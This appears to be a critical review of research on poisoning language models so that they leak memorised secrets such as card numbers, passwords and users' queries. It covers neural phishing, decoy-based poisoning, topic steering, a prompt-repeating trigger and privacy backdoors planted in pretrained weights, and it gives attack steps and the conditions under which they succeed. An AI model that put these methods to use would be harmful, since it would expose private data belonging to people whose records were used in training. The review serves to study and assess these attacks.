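| Pythia (160M) | 6% | 98% | 79% | 64% |
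| OPT (250M) | 10% | 100% | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 15% | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Al Mamun and colleagues summarise these results as "up to 86%", but several entries in the table are 100 per cent. No entry is 86 per cent, and the nine results above 0.3 average 85.7 per cent, so the figure may be an average that they described as a maximum. For three models that process images as well as text, they give a headline figure of 83 per cent, which is the lowest of the three results above 0.5. The other two are 88 and 90 per cent. Comparisons with other attacks should use the table and state the threshold.

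Larger models appear to be more vulnerable, but the Llama models differed from the rest in more than size. The researchers trained them on question-and-answer data instead of Wikipedia text, and updated only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, instead of the whole model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. The table suggests that LoRA does not protect against this attack, although the same models revealed none of the secrets at these thresholds without poison.

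Al Mamun and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small gave the social security number in their running example a probability of 0.003 without poison and 0.44 with data-only poison. Random guessing would give it a probability of about one in a billion, so the model had memorised the number even without poison. The poison made the number much easier to extract and recognise. An attacker who knows the prefix needs about 1,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the number when its probability is 0.003, but only six when it is 0.44.

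The baseline is not very stable. For the same number and model, they report an unpoisoned probability of 0.07 in one experiment, 0.003 in another and 0.002 in a third, and do not explain the difference. An increase to 0.44 is about sixfold from the highest of these and 220-fold from the lowest, so the improvement for a single secret depends heavily on which baseline is used. The results for 100 secrets are more reliable.

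This kind of attack should also work better than ranking on longer numbers. A probability of 0.44 for nine digits corresponds to about 0.91 per digit. At the same rate, a model would produce twelve unknown digits correctly about one time in three. This is only an extrapolation, since the published results do not separate the planted card numbers from the planted social security numbers.

### More poison is not always better

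In the one case that Al Mamun and colleagues describe, the attack worked best with an intermediate number of decoys. GPT-2 Small gave the true social security number a probability of only 0.09 with 50 decoys and 0.44 with 100, but the attack became weaker again with 500 or 1,000. The researchers believe that too many decoys raise the loss on wrong numbers so far that r leaves the range in which the attack succeeds.

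That explanation is incomplete, because if only the loss on the wrong numbers rose, r would fall and the true number would stand out more. A large dose presumably raises the loss on the true number as well, because the model learns to assign a low probability to every number in that position, and one genuine record is too little to offset a thousand decoys. The experiment used one secret and one model, so 100 is a rough guide. The best dose may well change with the size of the dataset, the number of training passes and how often the secret occurs.

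An attack on 100 secrets with 100 decoys each requires 10,000 poisoned records. The question-and-answer data for the Llama models had about 51,000 records, so if the researchers used the same number of decoys there, about one record in six was poisoned. An attacker targeting a single customer would need far fewer poisoned records, but a real attacker could not try different numbers of decoys on the victim's model and keep the one that worked best.

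### Conditions that favoured the attacker

All the models in the data-only experiments were trained for 20 passes over their data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* stopped training after three passes because its models had stopped getting better at predicting new text. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation of sensitive details kept rising until models had trained for about ten times as long as was best for predicting new text. Training for 20 passes therefore probably made the secrets easier to extract, with or without poison.

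Stopping training earlier would not necessarily have prevented the leaks. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes. Word-for-word memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the models reached their best performance. The data-only attack may well work after three passes too, but its success rate could be very different from the one in the table.

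The attacker also knew the record's format and the name in it, so in a record that reads "SSN number for Alice is" followed by the number, only the number was unknown. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable for a standard form but not for a sentence in an email. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, Al Mamun and colleagues do not report how much less often the attack succeeds when the attacker knows less of the text before the number.

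Al Mamun and colleagues' surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model. An attacker might guess the architecture if the victim fine-tunes a popular open model, but not if the victim keeps its choice secret. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack that worked with a surrogate from a different family. However, that attack used the surrogate to choose topics and rank outputs, not to predict how each poisoned record would change the victim's weights, so its success is only weak evidence that Al Mamun and colleagues' poison would work on a model whose architecture the attacker doesn't know.

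Finally, both groups planted their secrets many at a time, and some planted secrets can make others much easier to recover. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on bank customers' questions with made-up four-digit codes added. Codes that occurred four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the codes occurred four times, and 13.3 bits, the maximum possible, when some of the other codes occurred more often. The more frequent codes had this effect even though nobody had designed them as an attack.

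Al Mamun and colleagues' poison also added thousands of records in the same format as the secrets. Some of the increase could come from the model learning that format better, rather than from the text chosen for each decoy. Their baseline has no decoys, so it cannot separate these explanations. Training on the same decoys without the added text would have separated them. The results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that plain decoys with varied numbers would have made the attack less effective, but those results came from a much smaller dataset and a different measure of success.

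## Poisoning that teaches a model to memorise secrets it sees later

Tramèr and colleagues, like Al Mamun and colleagues, put the poison and the secret in the same training set. Panda and colleagues instead plant the poison before the model trains on the secret, so that the model will more readily memorise a certain kind of number when one appears later. They call this neural phishing. Their work is the main source for the claim that poisoning can expose card numbers, because it uses twelve-digit secrets to stand in for them.

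*Teach GPT To Phish*, a 2023 workshop paper by Panda, Zhang and colleagues, described an early version of the attack. The attacker used "blind data poisoning", adding training text without knowing the secret, to make the model associate a given prompt with that secret. The 2024 version makes the broader claim that the model can learn to produce the secret in response to many related prompts.

### Poison, fine-tuning and query

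The attack has three phases. Applied to the invented travel agency, it would run as follows:

1. The attacker places a few dozen short passages where a model developer will collect them. Each looks like ordinary text and ends in a made-up number. The model trains on them along with everything else.
2. The travel agency later fine-tunes that model on its emails, including the one with Maria Lind's card number. The attacker has no control over this phase, including when the number appears and how often.
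3. The attacker prompts the finished model with text like the text that came before Maria's number, and reads the digits that follow.

The attacker needs only the model's output, not its probabilities, and Panda and colleagues used greedy decoding.

### Why earlier poison might help

Panda and colleagues believe that the poison teaches the model a general tendency to memorise digits in a certain kind of context. This is plausible because nothing in a poisoned passage predicts the number at the end, so the model can lower its loss there only by storing the digits. Dozens of such passages might change the weights so that the model more quickly memorises other unpredictable digits in similar places. The attack succeeded less often when the poison contained only zeros instead of random digits, which fits this explanation.

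Another, simpler explanation is that the poison may only teach the model to write a number after that kind of text. Suppose that training on Maria's email raises the probability of each correct digit from 0.1 to 0.2, and the other nine digits share the rest equally. Random sampling would produce twelve correct digits in a row about four times in a billion, but greedy decoding would produce them every time, provided that the model writes digits at all. An unpoisoned model might continue with a sentence about the hotel instead. Poison that only made the model more likely to write a number could therefore reveal a weak memory without strengthening it.

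The experiments by Panda and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The researchers compare poisoned models with unpoisoned ones and count the numbers extracted in full, but they do not report exposure, which would not rise if the model had learned only the format.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers did measure exposure, and they found better evidence for the habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on screenshots paired with made-up reference codes. Codes that occurred once had a median exposure of 4.11 bits. When the researchers added other codes that occurred 8 or 16 times, the median for those same codes rose to 6.99 bits. For codes that occurred twice, it rose from 9.97 bits to the maximum of 14.29. Training on some secrets can evidently help a model memorise others, although the added codes were in the same training run, not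 an earlier one.

The same study suggests that memorisation depends on whether the input already contains the code. When it did, GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy the code, and median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 occurrences. When the input hid the code, the median reached its maximum of 13.29 bits by 16 occurrences. The poison in neural phishing should encourage memorising, because the text before the number doesn't contain it.

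### How the experiment worked

Panda and colleagues used three models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran most tests on the middle one. They chose Pythia because its developers had published copies of the models saved at regular points during pretraining. They fine-tuned the models mostly on the Enron emails.

Each passage containing a secret consisted of some everyday text, a short phrase naming a type of personal data, and random digits. The types included card numbers, social security numbers, bank accounts, phone numbers, home addresses and passwords. The secret was normally twelve digits long regardless of the type named, so the results do not show whether card numbers leaked more or less often than the other types.

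In the standard test, the researchers trained the model on batches of 64 passages, each with one poisoned passage, until they had used all the poison. They then trained it on the secret twice, 100 steps apart (a step is one update of the weights, after one batch). Afterwards, they prompted the model with the text before the secret and counted a success only if it produced every digit. They repeated the test at least 100 times for each reported result, each time with a newly trained model, new poison and a new secret.

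Success rates measured over a hundred runs are only moderately precise. If 10 runs succeed, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent. The unpoisoned models never produced a secret, but this does not prove that their risk is zero, because a true rate of 3 per cent would also give no successes in 100 runs about one time in twenty. The increase in success from poisoning is still far too large to be chance.

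Counting only complete numbers also misses partial leaks. In the failed attempts, the poisoned model often got the first six to nine digits right and then started repeating them. With a real card, an attacker who knew which digits were right would have three to six left to find. The check-digit test would reduce the possibilities to between 100 and 100,000.

### What the attacker has to know

Success depended heavily on how closely the poison resembled the text before the secret:

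| Poison | Number of poisons | Complete numbers extracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Unrelated everyday sentences | 50 | About 10% |
| Biography of an unrelated historical figure | Up to 100 | About 40% |
| The exact text before the secret | 25 | About 67% |

When the poison used unrelated sentences, the attacker did not know what the text before the secret was about or which type of personal data it would introduce. Adding more copies of the poison eventually made this attack less successful, because the model memorised the number in the poison and repeated it instead of the secret. A small change to the poison reduced this problem and raised success to about 15 per cent. With 100 runs per result, chance could explain the gap between 10 and 15 per cent, but not the gap between 10 and 40 per cent.

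The biography test represents an attacker who expects the secret to follow a short description of a person. This is a reasonable guess because chatbots often place such a description of the user at the start of the context. Biographies that were closer to the real one in wording or meaning worked no better than the historical figure's, unless the match was exact. Panda and colleagues write in their main text that the attacker could choose the same type of personal data as the secret, but in their appendix they write that these biographies named a different type. If the appendix is right, the poison did not need to mention card numbers to make the model leak one.

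Panda and colleagues say the attacker in this test needs to know nearly nothing about the target, which is true for writing the poison. But all the results in the table assume that the attacker later prompts the model with the exact text that comes before the secret. Someone who had never seen Maria's email could write a loosely similar biography, but could not supply that text.

In a further test, the researchers relaxed this assumption by changing ten personal details in the prompt, including the name, age, job and city, while keeping the wording around them. The attack succeeded more often. They conclude that the model had memorised the secret itself and not just the sequence of words leading to it.

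This result is less useful to an attacker than it sounds. If a prompt with the wrong name still produces Maria's number, the model has linked the number to the template rather than to Maria, and only one secret in this test used that template. If thousands of customers had filled in the same booking form, the model might produce somebody else's number or a mixture of several. A separate test with ten secrets does not show whether this would happen, because each secret had its own wording and type of data. The altered prompts show untargeted extraction more clearly than targeted extraction, as Furukawa and Oprea use those terms.

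### Copies, length and model size

Adding a second copy of the secret raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points and often more than doubled it. Most of the headline results use two copies, so they overstate the risk for a number that occurs only once. In the test with ten secrets, the success rate kept rising up to five copies. Secrets also leaked more often when their two copies were further apart, at least up to the 100 steps that Panda and colleagues tried. *Unmasking the Secret Code* also found higher exposure when 125 steps separated two occurrences than when 16 did. An email thread that quotes a card number over several days might therefore be riskier than one message that repeats it.

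Longer secrets were harder to extract. With 100 poisons that used the exact preceding text, the models produced at most 1 per cent of 21-digit secrets that occurred once, but nearly 20 per cent of those that occurred twice. These figures don't establish Panda and colleagues' claim that longer secrets are not exponentially harder to memorise. If a model gets each digit right 93 per cent of the time, it will get 21 digits right about 20 per cent of the time and 12 digits about 40 per cent of the time. Its success rate still falls exponentially with length, though far more slowly than with blind guessing, where each extra digit makes success ten times less likely.

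Larger models leaked more often across the three sizes tested, and so did models that had been trained for longer. Given enough poison, a model that had finished pretraining was more vulnerable than a copy saved about a third of the way through. Fine-tuning the model normally for 1,000 steps before the poisoning also made the attack more effective. Panda and colleagues suggest that a model already good at predicting the surrounding text learns the secret faster. They expected much larger models to be more vulnerable still, but three sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters are a weak basis for predictions about today's largest models.

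### Why the maximum is sometimes 50 and sometimes 80 per cent

The abstract by Panda and colleagues in the conference proceedings gives success rates "as high as" 50 per cent. A nearly identical abstract on the conference's website gives 80 per cent. The paper itself also gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent and does not explain the difference.

Neither figure is a typical success rate. The lower one cannot be the maximum over all the experiments, because the attack that used the exact preceding text succeeded about two thirds of the time. It may be left over from an earlier draft or refer to a narrower set of tests. The 80 per cent figure is consistent with the paper's other results, but it applies to conditions that strongly favour the attacker.

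### How long the poison lasts

An attacker who can poison only the pretraining data needs the effect to last until the model trains on the secret, possibly months later. To test this, Panda and colleagues took the copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model saved a third of the way through pretraining. They trained it on 50 poisons, then on clean Wikipedia text for 10,000 steps, and finally on the secret. The attack still succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, compared with almost 10 per cent when they started from the finished model. They suggest that the less trained model had more capacity left to learn lasting behaviour.

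They also tried a wait of 100,000 steps. They describe the less trained model's success rate as still fairly high but give no number.

These tests used poison that copied the exact text before the secret. Poison made of unrelated sentences lost its effect quickly, and success fell after even a short wait. The two most alarming claims about neural phishing therefore come from different experiments. One is that the attacker needs no knowledge of the secret's context, and the other is that poison planted in pretraining can work much later. An attacker who knows nothing about the context would have to place the poison shortly before the secret. Panda and colleagues do not say how long the loosely similar biographies keep working.

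A moderate delay between the poison and the secret could help the attacker when the poison used the exact text that precedes the secret. The poison's own digits compete with the secret, and the model probably forgot them faster than it lost the tendency to memorise. But too much poison early in pretraining weakened the attack. It made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the clean training that followed changed the weights more and erased more of the poison's effect.

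The test also only approximated pretraining, because the 50 poisons arrived in 50 consecutive steps. If an attacker scattered them evenly over Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps, they would be about 2,900 steps apart, and the model might forget much of each one before reaching the next. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that success depends on the absolute number of poisons, not their share of the data, which gives some reason to think the attack could still work. But it studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and it notes that continued clean training may eventually remove them in some settings.

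Persistence may also depend on model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers used poison to make models favour one named entity over another. After later training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Favouring a name is quite different from memorising digits, but this is still a reason not to combine two results from Panda and colleagues. They found that larger models leaked more when the secret followed soon after the poison, but they reported results for long waits between poison and secret for only one model size.

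### How long the secret lasts

The model also has to retain the secret after training on it until the attacker can query the finished model. In most of their tests, Panda and colleagues let the attacker query immediately. When they continued training on clean data after the secret, the model was still likely to produce it 400 steps later, especially if the attacker used 100 altered prompts and took a majority vote on the digits. After 1,000 steps, the success rate was zero.

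At 64 emails per batch, one pass over the half a million Enron messages takes about 7,800 steps, so a secret at a random position has only about a one in eight chance of falling within the last 1,000. Further passes give the model more chances to memorise the secret, but if there is only one pass, later training might overwrite most of the secrets before anybody can query the model.

Secrets seemed to last longer in the test with ten of them. After 4,000 clean steps, the attacker still had a better than 20 per cent chance of extracting at least one, and this fell to zero only after 10,000 steps. Part of the difference arises because extracting any one of the ten counts as a success. If all ten secrets were equally likely to survive, independently of one another, a 20 per cent chance of getting at least one would require only a 2.2 per cent chance for each. At that rate, 100 single-secret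 runs would produce no successes about one time in nine.

Conditions were also easier for the attacker in the test with ten secrets. The model trained on 100 poisons for each secret, at ten per batch, so poison made up roughly a sixth of the data during that part of training. The attacker knew almost the exact text before each secret and could make 100 guesses. With a short enough wait, the attack could often extract about five of the ten secrets at once.

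The forgetting result suggests that secrets near the end of fine-tuning are most at risk, but this depends on the learning rate. *Unmasking the Secret Code* reports the median exposure of four-digit codes that occurred eight times in different parts of GPT-OSS-20B's fine-tuning:

| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 bits | 8.74 bits | 13.29 bits |
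| Falling during training | 8.76 bits | 8.16 bits | 1.32 bits |

Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of fine-tuning. The last secrets the model sees then barely change its weights, and later training disrupts its memory of earlier ones less. The model may therefore retain a secret from early in fine-tuning better than the experiments by Panda and colleagues suggest, and may never memorise one that appears late.

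Borkar and colleagues found that later training on overlapping text could make email addresses extractable again after a model had stopped producing them.

### Whether the poison must come first

Panda and colleagues tested only poison that came before the secret, and similar poison after it might make the model forget the secret. An attacker who contributes to the same fine-tuning data as the victim cannot control the order. If the developer shuffles the data and trains on it once, an average of 25 out of 50 poisons will come before the secret, but every number from 0 to 50 is equally likely.

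When training makes several passes over the data, the order matters less, because the model sees all the poison before it sees the secret a second time. Al Mamun and colleagues trained on poison and secrets together for 20 passes and still extracted most of the secrets, so poison that follows a secret does not always erase it. But their poison works differently, and neither group tested putting all the poison after the secret. For neural phishing, there is evidence only for placing the poison first.

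### From random digits to real card numbers

Random digits are a fair substitute for a card's account digits but a poorer one for the whole number. An attacker who knows the issuer has only seven account digits left to find, so a real number should be easier to complete than twelve random digits. But a company's emails may contain hundreds of other cards from the same issuer, which the model could confuse, whereas Panda and colleagues never planted more than ten different secrets at a time.

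The fine-tuning method could also change the results. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* that LoRA cut memorisation by a factor of up to ten in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Panda and colleagues do not mention using LoRA, so their attack might succeed less often against a company that does. However, companies cannot safely assume this, because the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues succeeded against models trained with LoRA.

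Panda and colleagues did not release their code because of concerns about responsible disclosure, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Later studies test related attacks. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* mixes its poison with the target data and extracts other users' questions rather than digits. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), a dishonest supplier prepares a model to reveal the queries on which a customer later fine-tunes it. This is the closest to neural phishing because the preparation happens before the private data arrives, but the supplier controls the whole model rather than a few dozen passages. The "phishing model" in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* has a similar name but is a model-merging attack.

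## Poisoning that trains a model to repeat its training data on request

Neural phishing and the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues both aim to strengthen a model's memory of the secret. Poison can instead teach a model to write out memorised text whenever it sees a certain phrase or topic. The attacker writes examples of this behaviour into the poison, using text they already have, and hopes the model will do the same with other people's text.

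### Poison among the public's contributions

The most detailed test of this idea is *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, which Furukawa and Oprea published in September 2026. They consider a company that fine-tunes an untampered chat model on questions and answers contributed by the public, where one contributor is an attacker who wants to recover as many of the others' questions as possible. The attacker knows what the model is for, such as solving maths problems, but doesn't know which model the company started with and sees only the finished model's text output. The attacker targets the questions because good ones are expensive to collect, and anyone who has them can get the answers from the company's own model.

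Each poisoned contribution has two parts. The first is an ordinary question with its answer. The second is a request for a question on some topic, such as quadratic equations, with the question from the first part as the response. The model therefore learns to respond to such requests by writing out questions from its training data. After training, the attacker asks for questions on hundreds of topics and collects an average of 100 outputs per topic.

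An attacker who has never seen the training data doesn't know any prefixes from it, but can easily list the topics it probably covers. Without any poison, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B revealed 1.84 per cent of the maths questions when asked by topic, compared with 0.71 per cent when asked by common opening words. The standard attack used 100 poisoned records on only five topics, so the model must have extended the behaviour to topics that the poison did not cover.

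### What the poison added

The researchers measured each model before fine-tuning, after clean fine-tuning and after poisoned fine-tuning. They used about 5,000 questions from either OpenMathInstruct, a maths dataset, or AceReason, which covers maths and coding. They counted an output as near-verbatim extraction if its character-by-character similarity to a training question was above 0.80 for OpenMathInstruct or 0.75 for AceReason. They excluded the attacker's own questions.

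| Model | OpenMathInstruct: before | Clean | Poisoned | AceReason: before | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51% | 1.84% | 6.48% | 0.34% | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.77% | 0.00% | 1.90% | 6.07% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.46% | 1.85% | 4.47% | 0.26% | 1.21% | 5.53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.44% | 0.26% | 1.84% | 2.59% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B produced about two of the maths questions. Clean fine-tuning raised this to about 120 and poisoned fine-tuning to about 420, so the poison made the model reveal roughly 300 more questions than clean fine-tuning did.

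The effect varies considerably between models and datasets. For Llama on the maths questions, the poisoned rate was only half a percentage point above the clean one. The researchers report 3.18 per cent elsewhere for what appears to be the same test, so small differences in the table mean little. On a third dataset, Finance Alpaca, poisoning lowered the rate for both Qwen models, from 2.04 to 1.24 per cent in the larger one, but raised it for Llama and Mistral. Finance Alpaca's questions average only 12 tokens, compared with 64 for OpenMathInstruct and 170 for AceReason, so a model can more easily match them by chance.

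Doubling the number of poisoned records changed the share of questions revealed less than collecting more outputs did. Qwen2.5-14B revealed 8.84 per cent of the maths questions with 50 poisoned records, 8.44 per cent with 100 and 11.3 per cent with 200. When the researchers collected 1,000 outputs per topic instead of 100, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.48 to 19.31 per cent. With 100 poisoned records, the rate stayed around 7 per cent as the number of questions in the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000, so the number revealed rose from about 170 to 750.

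The attacker in these tests had one unrealistic advantage, because the questions in the poison came from the same dataset as the questions under attack. The researchers also tested an attacker who can only talk to a hosted chatbot and hope that the company trains on the conversations. In this version, the chatbot writes the questions in the poison. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.38 per cent with clean data to 3.49 per cent, a much smaller increase than in the earlier tests.

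Some of the matches may also be imitations, since poison that teaches a model to write questions in the style of a dataset should help it produce questions that happen to resemble the real ones. The researchers do not report how many matches they would find with similar questions that the model had not trained on, which would show how often this happens.

### Steering needs something to retrieve

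A variation on the experiment shows that the attack depends on the model having memorised the questions in its training data. Normally, the loss covered both questions and answers, so the model learned to predict the questions too. When the loss covered only answers, the poisoned rate for Qwen2.5-7B on maths fell from 6.48 to 1.70 per cent, not far above the clean rate of 1.19. The model could still learn to repeat questions from the poisoned examples, because their answers are themselves questions. But it had memorised much less of the other contributors' questions, so the attack revealed few of them.

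*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes an attack in which a dishonest supplier trains a model to repeat users' queries before a customer fine-tunes it. A model fine-tuned on conversations learns to predict what users write as well as how the assistant replies, but someone using the finished chatbot sees only the replies. The supplier's training steers those replies to resemble users' queries, which can expose stored queries.

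The researchers demonstrated this with queries beginning with "Please". The model had learned that users follow this with "provide" about 16 per cent of the time. When asked to repeat such a query, an ordinary fine-tuned model gave "provide" a probability of only 6 per cent, while the supplier's model gave it 17 per cent. The researchers also compared the probabilities of all possible next words using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The supplier's training reduced it from 0.61 to 0.11. The researchers conclude that the customer's fine-tuning stores the queries and that the supplier's training makes them accessible.

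### From maths questions to card numbers

The crowdsourcing attack recovers instructions written in ordinary language, so a model can use the patterns of English to fill in words it hasn't memorised. It can't fill in missing account digits this way.

An output can also pass the near-verbatim test despite errors in the digits that matter most in a card number. The invented sentence "Please put the hotel on my card, 4046 6534 5678 9010" has 52 characters. If a model reproduced the words and the eight issuer digits but got all of the last eight digits wrong, the similarity would be 44/52, or 0.85. That is high enough to count as extraction on the maths dataset, even though the output reveals nothing secret. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* gives an example of a match in which the model reproduced nearly all of a long programming exercise but changed a limit of 3,000 to 30.

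The use of topics is the part of the attack most likely to carry over. Most attacks that strengthen memorisation require the attacker to know the text before the secret. If the invented travel agency trained its chatbot on customers' messages, an attacker could attempt untargeted extraction by asking for messages about hotel bookings, without knowing how any customer had worded theirs.

The model would still have to store the digits accurately. Suppose a steered model starts to repeat Maria Lind's message once in 1,000 outputs and always gets the issuer digits right. If it gives each of the other eight digits a probability of 0.9, her full number will appear about once in 2,300 outputs. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the number will appear only once in 256,000. The attacker would also have to distinguish her number from those the model invented. The published extraction rates do not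 show how hard that would be, because they measure how many training questions appeared somewhere in the outputs, not how many of the outputs were real training questions.

### Passwords in suggested replies

Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Combing for Credentials*, tested steering on secrets instead of questions. They studied Smart Reply, a feature that suggests three short replies to an email or chat message. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and Bert2Bert, on 100,000 message-reply pairs from Reddit. They planted 100 secrets of a given type in the replies, such as email IDs (the part of an address before the @ sign), passwords, or login credentials that combined the two. Each secret followed a fixed label and could appear anywhere in a reply.

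The poison consisted of five message-and-reply pairs, or 0.005 per cent of the data. In each, the message asked for one type of secret and the reply listed five dummy values with the same label. After training, the attacker sent 20 queries, made up of that message and slight variations on it, and read the suggested replies. Only exact matches with a planted secret counted.

When each secret occurred ten times in the training data, the attack extracted about 22 email IDs, 37 passwords and 17 login credentials from GPT-2, out of 100 of each. At five occurrences, it extracted a significant number of secrets with poison but nothing meaningful without it. When each secret occurred only once, the attack extracted nothing. Without poison, it never extracted login credentials.

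The passwords came from a public list of the 10,000 most common ones, but guessing cannot explain the result. If each of the 60 suggested replies contained five different passwords, 300 random picks from the list would match only about three of the planted ones. The researchers also tested credentials made of an email ID and a passphrase of three random words, which is much harder to guess because even a list of 1,000 words allows about a billion combinations. Bert2Bert revealed 11 of the 100 pairs when it was poisoned and none when it wasn't. This result comes closest to showing that a model could reveal a card number, because the passphrase was unpredictable and the model had to link it to the right person.

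To see what the poison contributed, it helps to look at a stronger attacker, who could see the model's probabilities and compare them with those of the original pretrained model. The researchers gave this attacker 1,000 queries to an unpoisoned GPT-2 but only 20 to a poisoned one:

| Type of secret | No poison, 1,000 queries | Poison, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Email IDs | 49 | 32 |
| Passwords | 39 | 41 |
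| Credentials with a common password | 11 | 27 |
| Credentials with a passphrase | 8 | 33 |

The unpoisoned model had evidently stored many of the secrets, and the attacker could extract them with enough queries. For email IDs and passwords, poisoning mainly reduced the number of queries needed. Fewer queries also leave fewer wrong candidates to sort through, which matters if a website locks an account after a few failed logins. For credentials, poisoning exposed secrets that 1,000 queries to the unpoisoned model had not. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that no natural message would lead a model to reply with somebody's login, so the model had to learn such a message from the poisoned data.

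These results fit steering well, but they do not rule out stronger storage. The poison contained lists of labelled passwords, and training on them could also have helped the model memorise other labelled passwords. The researchers found that the secrets they extracted were often not those with the highest exposure. This is weak evidence that the extracted secrets were not the most strongly memorised, because the calculation compared strings of different lengths, and short strings tend to be more probable whether or not a model has memorised them.

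The conditions also favoured the attacker. The researchers trained GPT-2 for ten passes, although it predicted new text best after two. After only two passes, it revealed 3 email IDs, 22 passwords and about one login. The researchers also left out passwords made only of digits, because a company's data-cleaning software would probably remove them. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the attack works on numbers.

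### A trigger that repeats the prompt

Some attacks resemble training-data extraction but make a model reveal its prompt instead. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison. In one of their attacks, the poison imitated conversations in which a user's message ended with a trigger and the assistant repeated the message. After the models were further trained to be helpful and harmless, a trigger could still make them repeat their prompts. When triggered, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than unpoisoned models did in response to a carefully written request.

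This attack leaks the model's current context, such as an email that a customer-service assistant has just retrieved, so it would work equally well if the model had never trained on that email. The attacker would also need to get the trigger into a conversation whose context contained somebody else's data.

The experiment is still relevant to how long steering might last, because it shows that poisoned pretraining data can teach a model to copy text from its prompt when a trigger appears, and that later training does not necessarily remove this behaviour. But copying from the prompt is much easier than recalling a string from the weights, so a trigger for repeating training data might not survive later training as well.

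### Text the attacker already has

Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedParrot*, made a model reproduce copyrighted text that was not in its ordinary training data. They imagine a dishonest copyright holder who wants to accuse a developer of using a protected work. The attacker breaks the work into short overlapping runs of words and hides each run in a new, innocent-looking passage. A model that trains on enough of these passages can reconstruct the original.

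The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on about 40,000 passages of 32 words from recent books, leaving out the target passage and the rest of its book. They then gave the model the first quarter of the target and generated 10,000 outputs. When 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the closest output resembled the rest of the target about as well as the closest output from a model trained on 30 exact copies of the passage.

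This attack doesn't help anyone learn a secret, because the attacker needs the full text to make the poison. Applied to a card number, it would let a person plant fragments of their own number and then claim that the company had leaked it. The attack can also mislead tests for training data. One such test classifies a passage as training data if the model's loss on it is low enough. On an unpoisoned model, a test strict enough to reject the target text still recognised 84.1 per cent of the real training passages. With the strongest poison, a test that strict recognised only 1.6 per cent of them.

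### Models corrupted before fine-tuning

The remaining attacks can expose data the attacker has never seen, but they require control of the pretrained model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, alter a model's weights so that fine-tuning copies individual training examples into them. The simplest version uses a unit in the network that computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a single number called the bias. Suppose one training example activates the unit. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with h, and η is the learning rate, the training program changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x, the training example itself. For example, if x is (0.2, 0.7) and ηg is 0.5, the weights change by −0.10 and −0.35 and the bias by −0.50, and the ratios are 0.2 and 0.7.

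Further training would normally overwrite this copy. The attacker therefore sets the surrounding weights so that g is usually large and positive, in which case the same step also shuts the unit off. No later example activates the unit, so the copy survives until training ends. Feng and Tramèr extended the method to BERT, a text model, and ViT, an image model, and reconstructed dozens of fine-tuning examples. Both models were classifiers, not chatbots, and the most powerful attacks required access to the fine-tuned weights.

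Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, corrupt a pretrained model so that an attacker can more easily tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data (membership inference). The attacker must already have that record or a short list of candidates.

The dishonest supplier's attack in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* is the closest to the crowdsourcing attack, because it also extracts users' queries from a chatbot's output. Given the same request, an ordinary fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B revealed 9.1 per cent of a customer's queries, while a version from the dishonest supplier revealed 39.6 per cent. The highest rate in the study was 76.3 per cent of 5,000 queries, or 94.9 per cent if the attacker knew the opening words of every query.

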